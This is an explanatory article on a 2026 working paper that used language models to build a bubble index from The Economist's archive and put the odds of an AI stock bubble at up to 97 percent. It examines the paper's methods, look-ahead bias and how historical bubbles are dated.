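# The London Business School and Cambridge study that put the odds of an AI stock bubble at up to 97 percent

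## What the study reported and how to read a bubble probability

In finance, a bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what an asset's future income can justify. Economists commonly count the railway shares of the 1840s and the internet shares of the late 1990s as bubbles, and by 2026 many investors suspected another in AI stocks, the shares of companies that make AI chips, run data centers or sell AI systems. Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis tried to estimate how likely such a bubble was. They used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to analyze some 170 years of *The Economist*, the British weekly. From the results they built a bubble index, which tracks how strongly the press signals a bubble over time. One of their models gave a 97 percent probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026.

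The team comes from London Business School, where Grotteria is an assistant professor of finance, and the University of Cambridge. They released the study in November 2026 as a working paper on SSRN, a repository for social science research. *97 Prozent Blasen-Gefahr* (2026), a German news item about a new study with a 97 percent reading, was online by 19 November, so the paper was probably public by then. On 25 November, Grotteria and Othen (2026) presented the result on the business school's site in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. AI shares had already fallen a long way by then. The article's summary line combines the 97 percent with advice that leaders "should prepare for a crash".

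*研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the 97 percent came from a dynamic factor model, a statistical model that uses a few unobserved factors that change over time to explain why many series move together. The same model gave 92 percent at the dot-com peak in 2000, and two alternative models gave about 40 percent for September 2026. The researchers checked their index against 22 historical bubbles in ten countries. The index was higher in a month inside a bubble than in an ordinary month in 74 percent of comparisons, and in 94 percent for the dot-com bubble, according to *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that journalists' writing implied on average a 20 percent chance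 of a major crash within six months, while such crashes came only 5.7 percent of the time. It also reports that the index cut the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next twelve months by 11 percent.

These percentages measure different things, and reporters have mixed them up. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 94 percent as the index's probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash. According to Techkoll, 94 percent is the share of correct comparisons, so the figure comparable to 97 percent is Sputnik's 92 percent. Even the lower estimate of about 40 percent is far above the historical average, according to a description relayed by Techkoll.

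### A share worth 100 that trades at 180

Suppose a share will pay its owner 5 a year indefinitely, and investors want a return of 5 percent a year for bearing this kind of risk. The share is then worth 100. If it trades at 180, the income comes to 2.8 percent a year, less than investors want, so the income cannot be why they buy. They pay 180 because they expect to resell the share at 220. The extra 80 is the bubble, and it lasts as long as people keep expecting another buyer.

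Buyers in this example can know that the income does not support the price and still have a reason to buy. Suppose a buyer will either resell the share for 220 or, if the other buyers disappear, be left with a share worth 100. At a price of 180, the buyer breaks even on average when the chance of a resale is two in three, since two thirds of 220 plus one third of 100 is 180. A buyer who thinks a resale is more likely than that expects to make a profit.

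So much confidence might come from investors giving too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely. *Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) models investors who do this while learning about an asset's worth as they trade it. When they also buy for resale, the price reacts too little to good news at first, then overshoots, then crashes. Investors with rational expectations do not produce this path in the model, even when they speculate on resale.

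The example assumes that the share's value is known to be 100, but in a real market nobody can look it up. A standard formula puts the value of a share at D / (r − g), where D is next year's income, r is the return that investors require and g is the rate at which the income will grow forever. If D is 5, r is 5 percent and g is zero, the share is worth 100. If g is 2.2 percent, it is worth about 180. A price of 180 is therefore a bubble if income stays flat but fair if it grows by 2.2 percent a year, and the two cases look the same on the day of the trade. The range of plausible growth is much wider for AI companies. According to CFi.CN, Grotteria and colleagues stress that the technology itself is highly productive and that investors are still working out what it is worth, as they were with the internet, when many companies that raised large sums did not survive.

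Some researchers work backward from the price. Gao and Martin (2021), in *Volatility, Valuation Ratios, and Bubbles*, use option prices, valuation ratios and interest rates to calculate the minimum growth a rational investor would have to expect to be willing to hold the market. That minimum was unusually high in the late 1990s, and Gao and Martin considered the dividend growth it implied unreasonable. This method still requires someone to judge what growth is reasonable. The investment firm GMO (2026) avoids that judgment by looking only at price, and defines a bubble as an asset's inflation-adjusted price rising two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Anyone can apply this rule, but the stock of a company whose prospects have really improved can also meet the definition.

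### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how asset prices behave, doubts that the concept of a bubble is useful. "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly," he told NPR's *Planet Money* podcast in 2013. *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) replayed the clip.

Fama objects that anyone can call a rise in prices a bubble after a crash. Unless people can identify a bubble while it is happening and reliably forecast that prices will fall, the word means only that prices went up and then came down. He therefore challenged other economists to predict the next bubble.

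Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School has worked on that challenge for years. Greenwood defines a bubble loosely, as a market that gets carried away. According to *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Briefly's digest of the NPR broadcast, Greenwood and colleagues gathered the episodes in US stock market history that looked like bubbles and followed each for the next 24 months. About half never burst. Aircraft stocks in the 1950s, entertainment stocks in the 1960s and health care stocks in the late 1970s all more than doubled within two years and then kept climbing.

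That result partly supports Fama, because it means that a steep rise in prices does not identify a bubble. But the group also found that the episodes that ended badly tended to share warning signs, such as rapid and concentrated run-ups. Similar patterns sometimes came before lasting growth, so the signs make a bubble more likely but not certain. The newspaper index may be another such sign. Part of Fama's objection still applies to it, because its standard is a set of 22 known bubbles, which people could list with confidence only once they were over.

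### A bubble, a crash and a recession

The figure of up to 97 percent is Grotteria and colleagues' estimate of the probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026, not the probability of a crash. How likely a crash is within a given time, and how likely a recession is after one, are separate questions. Techkoll reports that the researchers distinguish identifying a bubble from predicting when it will burst. The newsletter The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, also warns that none of the study's figures measures the probability of an imminent crash or a broader downturn.

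A bubble can last for years before a crash, which is a large, fast fall in prices. Basco (2025), in *There is an artificial intelligence bubble*, dates the dot-com bubble from 1996 to 2000, so an investor who recognized it at the start and sold would have watched prices rise for about four years. Professionals have suffered from this delay. Julian Robertson, a fund manager, recognized the technology bubble of the late 1990s and closed his fund just before it burst, and Michael Burry had large paper losses before the subprime collapse he foresaw came in 2007. Both cases come from *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai.

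Figures for the whole market show a similar pattern. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* compares the ratio of share prices to the past ten years of earnings with later returns. High valuations were followed by low returns over the next ten years, but there was no correlation between valuations and returns over one year.

How much a bubble probability should change an estimate of the chance of a crash depends on how fast bubbles burst. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a market in a bubble has a 15 percent chance of crashing in any six months and any other market has a 4 percent chance. If the probability of a bubble is 97 percent, the chance of a crash within six months is 0.97 × 15 + 0.03 × 4, or about 15 percent. If the probability of a bubble is 40 percent, the chance of a crash is about 8 percent. The gap between the study's models, from near certainty to less than even odds,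 would then matter much less than it sounds to someone planning for the next six months. It would matter more if bubbles burst faster.

Whether a recession follows depends on much besides share prices. Basco notes that the dot-com bubble ended in a relatively mild recession and the property bubbles of around 2006 in a catastrophic one. The usual explanation for the difference is that households and banks had borrowed heavily against houses, so falling house prices spread losses through the banking system. A measure based on how *The Economist* writes about speculation is not designed to track that kind of debt.

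Some other published odds refer to the same quantity as the 97 percent. In *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian. Lamont had said "not yet" in January, but by November he put the chance that an AI bubble already existed at 70 percent. He reached the figure by judgment. It is comparable with the study's 97 and 40 percent if everyone means the same thing by a bubble, which the rival definitions make doubtful.

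These probabilities are hard to check. A forecaster who gives a 97 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 97 percent of the time. Statisticians call this match calibration. There is no agreed date for deciding whether a bubble existed. Even a crash wouldn't prove that one did, because prices can also crash when bad news lowers what a company is really worth. The sample is also small, at 22 episodes.

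### Why the researchers turned to newspapers

In the example of the share at 180, whether the price is a bubble price depends on why buyers pay it. One buyer may expect the company's income to grow while another expects to resell at 220, and the price alone can't distinguish them. Their reasons might show up in what people write at the time. Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) argue for using text in *Bubbles Talk* because theories of bubbles rest on investors' beliefs, which the stories going round a market can reveal. They use the theories to decide which features of the stories to measure.

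*A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (Atsiwo, 2025) combines text with numerical data to predict bubbles in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It first dates the bubbles with a statistical test for explosive growth in prices, then extracts the sentiment of financial news articles, and finally uses that sentiment with macroeconomic indicators to predict the bubble periods. Atsiwo identifies bubbles from prices, whereas Grotteria and colleagues take theirs from history, which lets them go back to the railway mania of the 1840s.

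A weekly that has appeared since 1843 suits this purpose because its writers described each boom without knowing how it would end. But they also watched share prices, so the index may partly reflect rising prices. They also warned far too often. "The press cries wolf all the time," Grotteria said in a statement that Wilkins quotes. To account for this, the study compares the press with its own past to see whether journalists are "warning louder than usual".

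The study started with about 796,000 articles, which Techkoll dates from 1843 to 2013. Wilkins reports that the language model picked out around 468,000 that discussed financial markets substantively, and that each received scores on several measures related to bubbles. According to CFi.CN, the model looked for language about excessive speculation, worries over valuations, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. The authors built the index from the scores and compared it with the 22 historical bubbles. Three statistical models, each weighting the scores differently, then turned them into probabilities. Sputnik says the authors extended the index to September 2026, so if the archive does stop in 2013, the reading for AI stocks must draw on material from outside it.

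## How language models scored The Economist's archive

Grotteria and colleagues started with 796,000 articles from 1843 to 2013, or about 390 a month and 90 an issue. The count therefore probably includes short notices and market reports as well as full articles.

About 468,000 of the articles, or 59 percent, passed the filter for substantive discussion of financial markets. Such a large share suggests that the filter was generous, since The Economist also covers politics, science and books, although much of the early paper was commercial news.

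Wilkins describes two kinds of score for each remaining article, one for whether specific financial indicators are present and one for how intense its speculative narrative is. CFi.CN also reports an average crash risk of 20 percent. An average is calculated from individual estimates, so the model presumably estimated how likely each writer made a crash sound.

Finally, the researchers combined the scores into a time series, which must be monthly because Techkoll reports a comparison of bubble months with ordinary ones.

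The news accounts of the study do not name the language model, quote its prompts or give the formula for combining the scores. Wilkins calls the model "specially-trained", which could mean that the researchers adjusted it on labeled examples or only that they wrote detailed instructions for it. A prompt's wording can change the result a good deal. A model told to find articles that mention a bubble will count a columnist who denies that there is one, but it should leave that columnist out if it is told to find writers who think prices are too high.

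### An earlier study with a published prompt

Leland Bybee of Yale University had already used a language model to generate economic predictions from old news, and published the prompt, in *The Ghost in the Machine* (2023). He took 300 random articles from each month of *The Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 2021, about 137,000 in total. He gave each headline to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with the question "Do you think this news will increase or decrease" followed by a quantity such as the S&P 500 or the consumer price index. The model had to answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain", then give its confidence and the size of the effect on a scale from 0 to 1, and explain its answer in fewer than 25 words. Given a headline about Japan opening its phone market to American firms, it predicted that the S&P 500 would rise because US phone companies would have room to grow.

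Bybee calculated a monthly figure by subtracting the percentage of "decrease" answers from the percentage of "increase" answers. If 150 of a month's 300 articles got "increase" and 90 got "decrease", the figure would be 50 minus 30, or 20 percentage points.

The resulting series resembled survey responses from the time. Its correlation was 0.35 with a monthly survey of individual investors and 0.59 with a quarterly survey of chief financial officers, about as close as the surveys are to each other. It also had the same faults as the surveys, in that expectations rose after prices had risen, and high expectations tended to come before low returns.

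Bybee then extended the series back to 1900 with articles from *The New York Times* and built a measure of sentiment from the systematic errors in the model's expectations. Finally, Bybee applied this measure to Greenwood and colleagues' collection of steep price rises in US industries. Industries whose shares moved more strongly with sentiment were more likely to crash. A simple cutoff rule based on such measures predicted around 80 percent of the crashes. A jump in prices also lifted sentiment more in the rises that ended in a crash than in the others.

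A language model can extract useful information about bubbles from old newspapers. But Bybee's measure is high when expectations are too optimistic, while part of Grotteria and colleagues' index is high when journalists are worried. Both measures could work, since a skeptical journalist can describe other people's euphoria and worry about it in the same article. Bybee's results also strengthen the suspicion that the index partly reflects rising prices.

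### One article on its way into the index

Suppose a correspondent writes during a boom about Larkfield, an invented online grocer that has never made a profit. Its shares tripled on their first day of trading. The correspondent describes office workers who borrowed to buy the shares, quotes a fund manager who finds the price absurd but has not sold, and mentions that a central banker urged caution last week.

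The article passes the filter because most of it is about the market for Larkfield's shares. A report on city traffic that mentions Larkfield's delivery vans would not pass. The table shows scores that a model might give the article and three others from the same month. It has a column for each kind of language the study's model looked for and one for crash risk. The scale from 0 to 1 and all the numbers are made up, and a real month would have about 230 such articles.

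| Article | Speculation | Valuation worry | Official warning | Euphoria | Implied crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's first day | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 35% |
| A bank merger | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5% |
| Government bond yields | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5% |
| The week in shares | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Average for the month | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 15% |

If the four scores count equally, the month's reading is 0.25. If the average month since 1843 had a reading of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.04, this month would be 2.5 standard deviations above average. This is one way to measure whether the press is "warning louder than usual", as Grotteria put it. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but the study's three models each weight the scores differently.

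The filter also affects the average. At the study's ratio, four financial articles would come with about three on other subjects. If those three stayed in and scored zero, the month's reading would fall from 0.25 to 0.14, below normal. Heavy coverage of a war or an election would then look like calm in the markets. The filter prevents this, but editors may run more articles about shares during a boom, and an average over financial articles alone does not reflect that increase.

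Larkfield is an easy case. The Economist's recent *How to spot a bubble* is a harder one. It looked for spikes in Google searches for investment fads, on the theory that a bubble draws in the most small traders just before it bursts, and tested this on a range of manias, including bitcoin and Dogecoin. The article uses many bubble-related words, but much of it is about past manias and how to measure them. A model that scores vocabulary would therefore rate it as a stronger warning about the present than a careful reader would.

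### From 2013 to September 2026

Sputnik and Techkoll both give the archive's dates as 1843 to 2013, which fits the "170 years" in Grotteria and Othen's summary. That leaves a gap of almost 13 years before the September 2026 reading.

Of these outlets, only Sputnik mentions the step from one date to the other, and it does not explain it. Its Chinese verb can mean either that the researchers calculated the index up to September 2026 or that they projected it. Grotteria's remark that journalists are warning louder than usual "right now" suggests that the newer material is recent journalism. It could be from later issues of *The Economist*, its website or other publications, but it is unclear from the accounts which.

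The choice matters for the comparison with the dot-com bubble because the archive covers 2000, for which the dynamic factor model gives 92 percent, but not 2026, for which it gives 97 percent.

The Larkfield numbers show how a change of source could distort the comparison with 2000. Suppose the archive's readings average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and reached 0.25 at the dot-com peak, 2.5 standard deviations above normal. Suppose also that the newer source has a reading of 0.21 in an ordinary month because it publishes more commentary on markets. A reading of 0.27 from that source in September 2026 would appear to be 3 standard deviations above normal and worse than 2000. But the change of source accounts for 0.06 of that reading. Without it, the reading would be 0.21, only 1.5 standard deviations above normal and well below the dot-com peak. A source with lower ordinary readings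 than the archive would make 2026 look too safe.

The usual remedy is to score both sources over years when both exist, say 2005 to 2013, measure the gap between them and subtract it. That works if the gap is constant. But if the newer source is only slightly gloomier in quiet years and much gloomier in booms, an overlap of mostly quiet years will understate the gap in booms.

Later issues of *The Economist* would be the safest choice, but even they might not match the archive. A website carries short daily pieces that never appear in print, and a collection downloaded from the web may lack the small notices that a scanned archive includes. Either difference would change the mix of articles behind each monthly average. Writers may also have used the word "bubble" more freely since the 2008 crash, in which case the same level of concern would now produce a higher score.

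### A model that knows how 1929 ended

A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Any large model of the 2020s has learned from many accounts of how the booms of 1929 and 2000 ended, which the journalists whose articles it scores did not know when they wrote. If this knowledge affects the scores, the index has look-ahead bias, the error of testing past forecasts with information nobody had at the time.

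Suppose an article from August 1929 mentions that loans to stockbrokers have risen again. A reader at the time might have thought this routine. A model that recognizes the date may score the article as an alarm because its training data covers the crash that October. The index then reads high for August 1929 and seems to have detected the danger in advance, when the score actually comes from hindsight.

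Researchers can remove names and dates so that the model is less likely to recognize the period. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) write in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* that this masking can destroy information. It may also fail, since an article about internet start-ups with no profits reveals its decade even without names. Even perfect masking would leave a subtler bias, because models learn what a bubble sounds like largely from histories written after the crashes. Talk of a new era in business was an ordinary opinion in 1928 and counts as a warning sign today because historians of failed booms made it famous.

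Some questions are more likely than others to draw on a model's memory of what happened later. A model can judge whether investors in an article sound euphoric from the text alone, but when it estimates the likelihood of a crash, it may also use whatever else it knows. The study's results are mildly reassuring on this point. A model that answered purely from memory would have put the average crash risk near the true frequency of 5.7 percent. The average estimate was 20 percent, which suggests that the model mostly followed the journalists, who worried too much. It could still have raised the scores slightly just before real crashes, and even a small increase in the right months would make the index look better in tests.

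Wilkins, Sputnik, CFi.CN and Techkoll mention no safeguard against look-ahead bias in the study, so the paper may or may not have one. If the researchers trained the model on labeled examples, which is one possible reading of Wilkins's wording, hindsight could also have influenced the labels.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by testing a model only on events after its cutoff. Bybee collected *Wall Street Journal* articles from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, and found that the model's expectations matched the surveys about as well as before. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) used the same cutoff. The model's training data did not cover the later surge in British inflation, but its answers still tracked the overall results of a Bank of England household survey. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines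 from after its cutoff and asked how share prices would respond. Portfolios based on its answers moved in the right direction on about 90 percent of days, but that figure includes the first reaction to the news, which happens too fast to trade on.

These results show that language models can interpret economic news without information about what comes next, but they provide less evidence about bubbles. Bybee's check compares the model with what people believed, and a model can match people's beliefs in 2022 and still have memorized the crash of 1929. Grotteria and colleagues also could not repeat the check on a useful scale, because only a few years of news are newer than a modern model's cutoff, and those years contain at most one or two bubbles, compared with 22 in the study's historical test.

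He and colleagues took a more thorough approach and built models trained only on text up to a given year. Their ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT each come in 26 yearly versions, from 1999 to 2024. The first version of each learned only from text published before 2000, and each later version adds text up to its own year. To measure look-ahead bias, they used news headlines to predict companies' next-day share returns from January 2008 to July 2023. They converted the headlines into lists of numbers with a language model, fitted regressions linking those numbers to the next day's returns, and made each forecast using only regressions from earlier months. Then they simulated buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the tenth with the worst.

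If knowledge of the future had been helping ordinary language models, ChronoBERT, which was trained only on text from before the period it was tested on, should have done clearly worse. Its return relative to risk was about the same as that of Llama 3.1, a much larger model from Meta without that restriction. Songrun He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this application. They stress that its size depends on the model and the task, partly because the regression can make up for a language model's weaker understanding of the text.

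A modest bias in daily returns is weak evidence that the bubble index is only modestly biased for famous bubbles. Few models will have memorized what one company's shares did on a particular day in 2011, so an unrestricted model probably had little to recall. But the crashes of 1929 and 2000 are among the most written-about events in financial history.

Researchers could test for hindsight directly by using a 1999 version of ChronoGPT to score *The Economist*'s articles from the last months before the dot-com crash and comparing the scores with a modern model's. If the scores agreed, hindsight could hardly explain the high readings for that bubble. But ChronoGPT is about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and might fail at questions that a modern model answers easily, so a disagreement could mean either hindsight in the modern model or mistakes by ChronoGPT. The test also would not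 help with earlier episodes such as 1929, because every version of ChronoGPT was trained on text written after that crash.

Look-ahead bias can't have directly raised the scores for September 2026, because no model knew how the AI boom would end. If hindsight raised the scores for past bubbles, 2026 reached a comparable level without it, and the comparison with 2000 would understate the current alarm. But the researchers used past bubbles to judge what a high reading means. If hindsight made those bubbles stand out too much, a high reading today is weaker evidence than the historical record suggests, and a probability derived from that record would be too high.

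### One British weekly

Using a single publication makes the index more consistent than a mixture of newspapers would, but it also ties the index to the habits of one editorial office. During the railway mania of the 1840s, the earliest well-known bubble in the study, *The Economist* and *The Times* ran critical editorials. Specialist railway periodicals earned much of their income from advertisements for new railway companies and had good reason to keep the excitement going. An index built from the railway press would probably have found plenty of euphoria and little worry in the same months.

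Contemporary critics accused *The Times* and *The Economist* of causing the collapse with those editorials. Modern evidence makes some influence plausible. In *Crash Narratives* (2023), Kim, Goetzmann and Shiller found that investors gave higher probabilities of a crash the day after stories about crashes appeared in the financial press. Such stories also coincided with more internet searches about crashes. Press warnings therefore partly cause the fear that an index like this one is supposed to detect. News about the study could also raise the index, since an article about a 97 percent chance of a bubble would itself get a high score.

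*The Economist* prints most of its articles without a byline and edits them toward a common voice, so one editor's belief that markets have become irrational could influence the coverage for years. Comparing *The Economist*'s coverage with its own past coverage corrects for a constant tendency to worry, but not for a change of editor.

Some of the movement in the index is also bound to be chance. Suppose that one in ten of a month's 230 financial articles normally contains a warning about speculation. Even if nothing changed in the markets, that share would vary by about two percentage points from month to month because of which articles the editors happened to run. Averaging over several months reduces this noise but makes the index slower to react.

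Limited coverage of distant markets may be the greater weakness. The 22 historical bubbles come from ten countries, and a London weekly may run only a few articles about a boom in a small foreign market. Suppose three of a month's 230 articles concern such a boom and score 0.8, while the rest average the usual 0.15. The month's reading rises by less than 0.01, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so an index that pools all countries would hardly register the bubble. Pooling would also make it hard to tie a high reading to AI stocks, because worried articles in September 2026 could also have concerned government debt or cryptocurrencies. Separate scores for each country or type of asset would avoid both problems, but it is unclear from the news accounts whether the researchers kept them.

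Scoring a second newspaper would help with several of these problems. Bybee used *The New York Times* back to 1900, so a suitable archive exists, with more American coverage and different editors. If the same questions produced high readings for the same months in that archive, the result would depend much less on the judgment of *The Economist*'s editors in London.

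## The 22 historical bubbles the index was tested against

Grotteria and colleagues compared their index with 22 bubbles in ten countries, but news coverage of the study names only four. Techkoll lists the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. Wilkins quotes a sentence from the paper that adds the savings and loan crisis, in which about a thousand US mortgage lenders failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, many of them after reckless lending on property. It is unclear from the coverage who identified the 22 episodes or how the researchers chose the months each began and ended. CFi.CN describes them as known bubbles, which suggests the list came from existing histories.

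Wilkins credits the index with identifying "many" historical bubbles, so it presumably missed some. The three named successes are all from the last few decades of the archive and all involve the United States. Techkoll mentions the railway mania only as one of the bubbles the researchers examined, so it is unclear whether the index detected it. It is still the most useful of the four to examine closely, because historians have studied how *The Economist* covered it.

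### The railway mania

In 1844 and 1845, promoters in Britain launched more than 1,000 railway companies. A promoter would announce a route, advertise for investors and ask Parliament for permission to build. *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845. Prices fell steeply that autumn, and by the end of the decade the index was well below its 1843 level. Someone who bought at the peak and held until then would have lost more than half their money, excluding dividends.

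Many of the new schemes collapsed or merged, but by 1852 Britain had most of the railway network it would use into the twentieth century. Dividends changed considerably during the episode, so part of the rise and fall in prices may have reflected real changes in what the shares were worth.

*The Economist* opposed the speculation in April 1845, while prices were still rising. It argued that many shareholders had bought only to speculate and would be unable to pay their calls, the further installments that companies demanded as they built. The *Railway Times*, the most widely read railway paper, earned an estimated £14,000 a week from railway companies' advertisements. When prices crashed, its editors blamed brokers and dealers who wanted "to get possession of valuable stock at reduced prices".

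Campbell and colleagues tested whether critical editorials brought the market down, as people claimed at the time, and whether enthusiastic coverage had inflated it. They digitized every page of the *Railway Times* from 1843 to 1850, and *The Economist*'s front pages and railway coverage, and used software to measure how positive the articles were. For the years around the peak, they also read the articles and graded the tone themselves, which let them separate reports of past events from forecasts. They compared the coverage with weekly prices for 591 railway stocks.

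The researchers found that the tone of press coverage responded to share prices, and that prices may have responded in turn to reports of past events. Journalists' forecasts had no detectable effect on prices, and the critical editorials in *The Times* and *The Economist* did not set off the fall. Companies that received more coverage did not earn higher returns once the researchers allowed for other factors. These tests have limited precision because railway shares traded infrequently. In more than half of the weekly observations the stock had not traded, and the researchers assumed that its price had stayed the same.

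This makes it less likely that press warnings cause the crashes they seem to predict, at least in the 1840s. Kim and colleagues found that modern readers become more afraid of a crash after reading about one, but that doesn't mean enough of them sell to move prices. The 1840s finding is less reassuring about whether the bubble index does more than follow prices.

*The Economist*'s April attack was an early warning, but it was only one article. Campbell and colleagues found just 16 editorials in the magazine between 1843 and 1850 that concentrated on railways, or about one every five or six months. A monthly average over all financial articles would depend much more on the magazine's weekly railway section, which began in January 1845 and grew into a supplement, the *Railway Monitor*, in October, a few weeks before the crash. The index could show a strong signal for the episode if the archive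 that Grotteria and colleagues used includes the supplement, or a faint one if it does not.

*The Economist* also has no coverage from a quiet period before the railway mania, because it first appeared in September 1843, when railway shares had already begun to rise. Grotteria and colleagues compare warnings with the newspaper's usual level, which for this bubble they can find only in later years, so a reader in 1845 could not have made the comparison.

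### How the choice of dates affects the score

A historian could date the start of the railway mania from the rise in share prices in 1843 or the rush of new companies in 1844, and could date its end to the peak, the crash or the point when prices stopped falling. The table shows how much these choices can matter. Its readings are invented, but they follow the pattern that Campbell and colleagues found, in which the press reacts to the market, so they are highest during the crash.

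| Period | Reading | Dated by rising prices | Dated by new companies | Dated by late boom and crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1843 | 0.14 | Bubble | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Early 1844 | 0.15 | Bubble | Bubble | Ordinary |
| Late 1844 | 0.17 | Bubble | Bubble | Ordinary |
| Early 1845 | 0.22 | Bubble | Bubble | Bubble |
| Late 1845 | 0.30 | Ordinary | Bubble | Bubble |
| Early 1846 | 0.24 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Bubble |
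| Late 1846 | 0.16 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Early 1847 | 0.18 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Correct comparisons | | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |

The last row shows how often the bubble period has the higher reading when each bubble period is compared with each ordinary one. The same eight readings make the imaginary index look worse than a coin toss or perfect, depending on which set of dates is used. The first set, on which the index fails, should matter most to an investor who wants a warning before prices fall. The index looks perfect on the third set largely because articles about the crash are counted as detections of the bubble.

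The savings and loan episode could have this problem, since its name refers to the crisis rather than the boom before it. If its dates include the years when lenders were failing, alarmed reports of the failures would count in the index's favor. The authors name the housing episode more carefully, calling it the boom "preceding the global financial crisis".

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a researcher who has seen the index can easily find good historical reasons for dates that happen to fit it. The simplest safeguard is to take the dates from someone who never saw the index, as Grotteria and colleagues did if they used published histories. But historians also date bubbles with the crash in mind, and may place the start at the point when people at the time began to sound worried.

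### Booms that never became famous

Histories of bubbles mostly cover booms that ended in crashes. In 虎嗅网's *对话经济学家朱宁* (2026), an interview on a Chinese business site, the economist Zhu Ning says a boom counts only as "irrational exuberance" until it bursts. Zhu says bubbles need four conditions: a new technology or product, plentiful money, government support and a rush of inexperienced young investors. Even when all four are present, Zhu would confirm a bubble only after prices had fallen by 40 to 50 percent.

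William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler studied US shares from 1792 to 2024 and counted a bubble only when a crash wiped out the gains of a large boom. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*, they describe such episodes as extremely rare. Their rule is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't test whether prices are too high, so an overpriced market that drifted down for fifteen years would not count as a bubble.

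If the 22 episodes are the famous ones, the months of every other boom count as ordinary, which can lower or raise the index's measured accuracy. If *The Economist* warned about US aircraft shares in the 1950s, for example, the high readings count as false alarms because that boom lasted. But some bubbles probably deflated slowly without attracting much attention, and low readings in those months count as correct even though the index missed a bubble.

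A bigger problem is that most ordinary months are quiet, so an index can score well by separating booms from quiet months even if it cannot separate bubbles from lasting booms, meaning those that kept their gains. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 ordinary months are quiet and 50 fall in lasting booms. Suppose also that a bubble month has the higher reading in 80 percent of comparisons with quiet months but in only 50 percent of comparisons with lasting booms, which is no better than chance. The bubble month then has the higher reading in 78.5 percent of all comparisons, slightly above the 74 percent reported for the real index.

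AI shares had clearly boomed by September 2026, but it was unclear whether the boom resembled the dot-com bubble or the aircraft boom. Comparing bubble months with quiet months does little to answer that question. A more useful test would compare bubble months only with months in booms that held their gains. This would require a list of booms compiled without regard to how they ended.

### A list built from old newspapers

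In *A New Chronology of U.S. Asset Price Bubbles, 1825-1929*, a preliminary draft, Botsch and Jalil (2018) set out to make such a list for the United States. They explain that earlier researchers had either applied a numerical cutoff to price indexes or relied on the economist Charles Kindleberger's history of famous bubbles, which leaves out obscure ones. Price indexes cannot be built where records do not survive, as with US real estate before 1890, and an index for the whole market can hide a bubble in one industry.

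Botsch and Jalil define a bubble as prices above fundamental value because traders hope to resell soon at a profit. They searched more than a century of leading financial newspapers for key words likely to signal a bubble and read every article that contained them. They classified the episodes from what people wrote at the time, then checked them against whatever price data survived. Their definition includes Ponzi schemes, in which participants hope to profit by selling to newcomers, but excludes investments that failed because buyers expected more income than they got. An episode can qualify even if prices never collapsed.

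They had theoretical reasons for not relying on prices alone. Suppose a share worth 100 trades at 180 and pays 5 a year, and investors want a return of 5 percent. The extra 80 can persist if it grows by 5 percent a year, to 84 after the first year, which raises the price to 184. The owner gains 4 from the price and 5 in income, and that total of 9 is 5 percent of 180. The price rose by only 2.2 percent, so a rule based on steep rises would miss the bubble.

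Statistical tests can also be very weak. Botsch and Jalil cite a 1986 calculation by the economist Lawrence Summers that standard tests would need more than 5,000 years of data to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting a large, persistent gap between the stock market's price and its fundamental value.

Newspapers can fill some of these gaps because journalists recorded why people were buying. This makes them a reasonable source for Botsch and Jalil, who want to know what economic conditions produce bubbles and what happens to the economy afterward. But a list of bubbles compiled from newspapers would be a poor test for an index also built from newspapers. Suppose a country had ten bubbles and its newspapers reported only seven. The list would contain those seven, and an index based on the same articles could detect them all and appear to have caught every bubble, even though it missed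 three.

Using separate newspapers to define the bubbles and to build the index, for example American papers for the bubbles and *The Economist* for the index, would help somewhat. The test would then show whether a London weekly agreed with American journalists. That would be informative, but editors read one another's papers and can all miss the same bubble.

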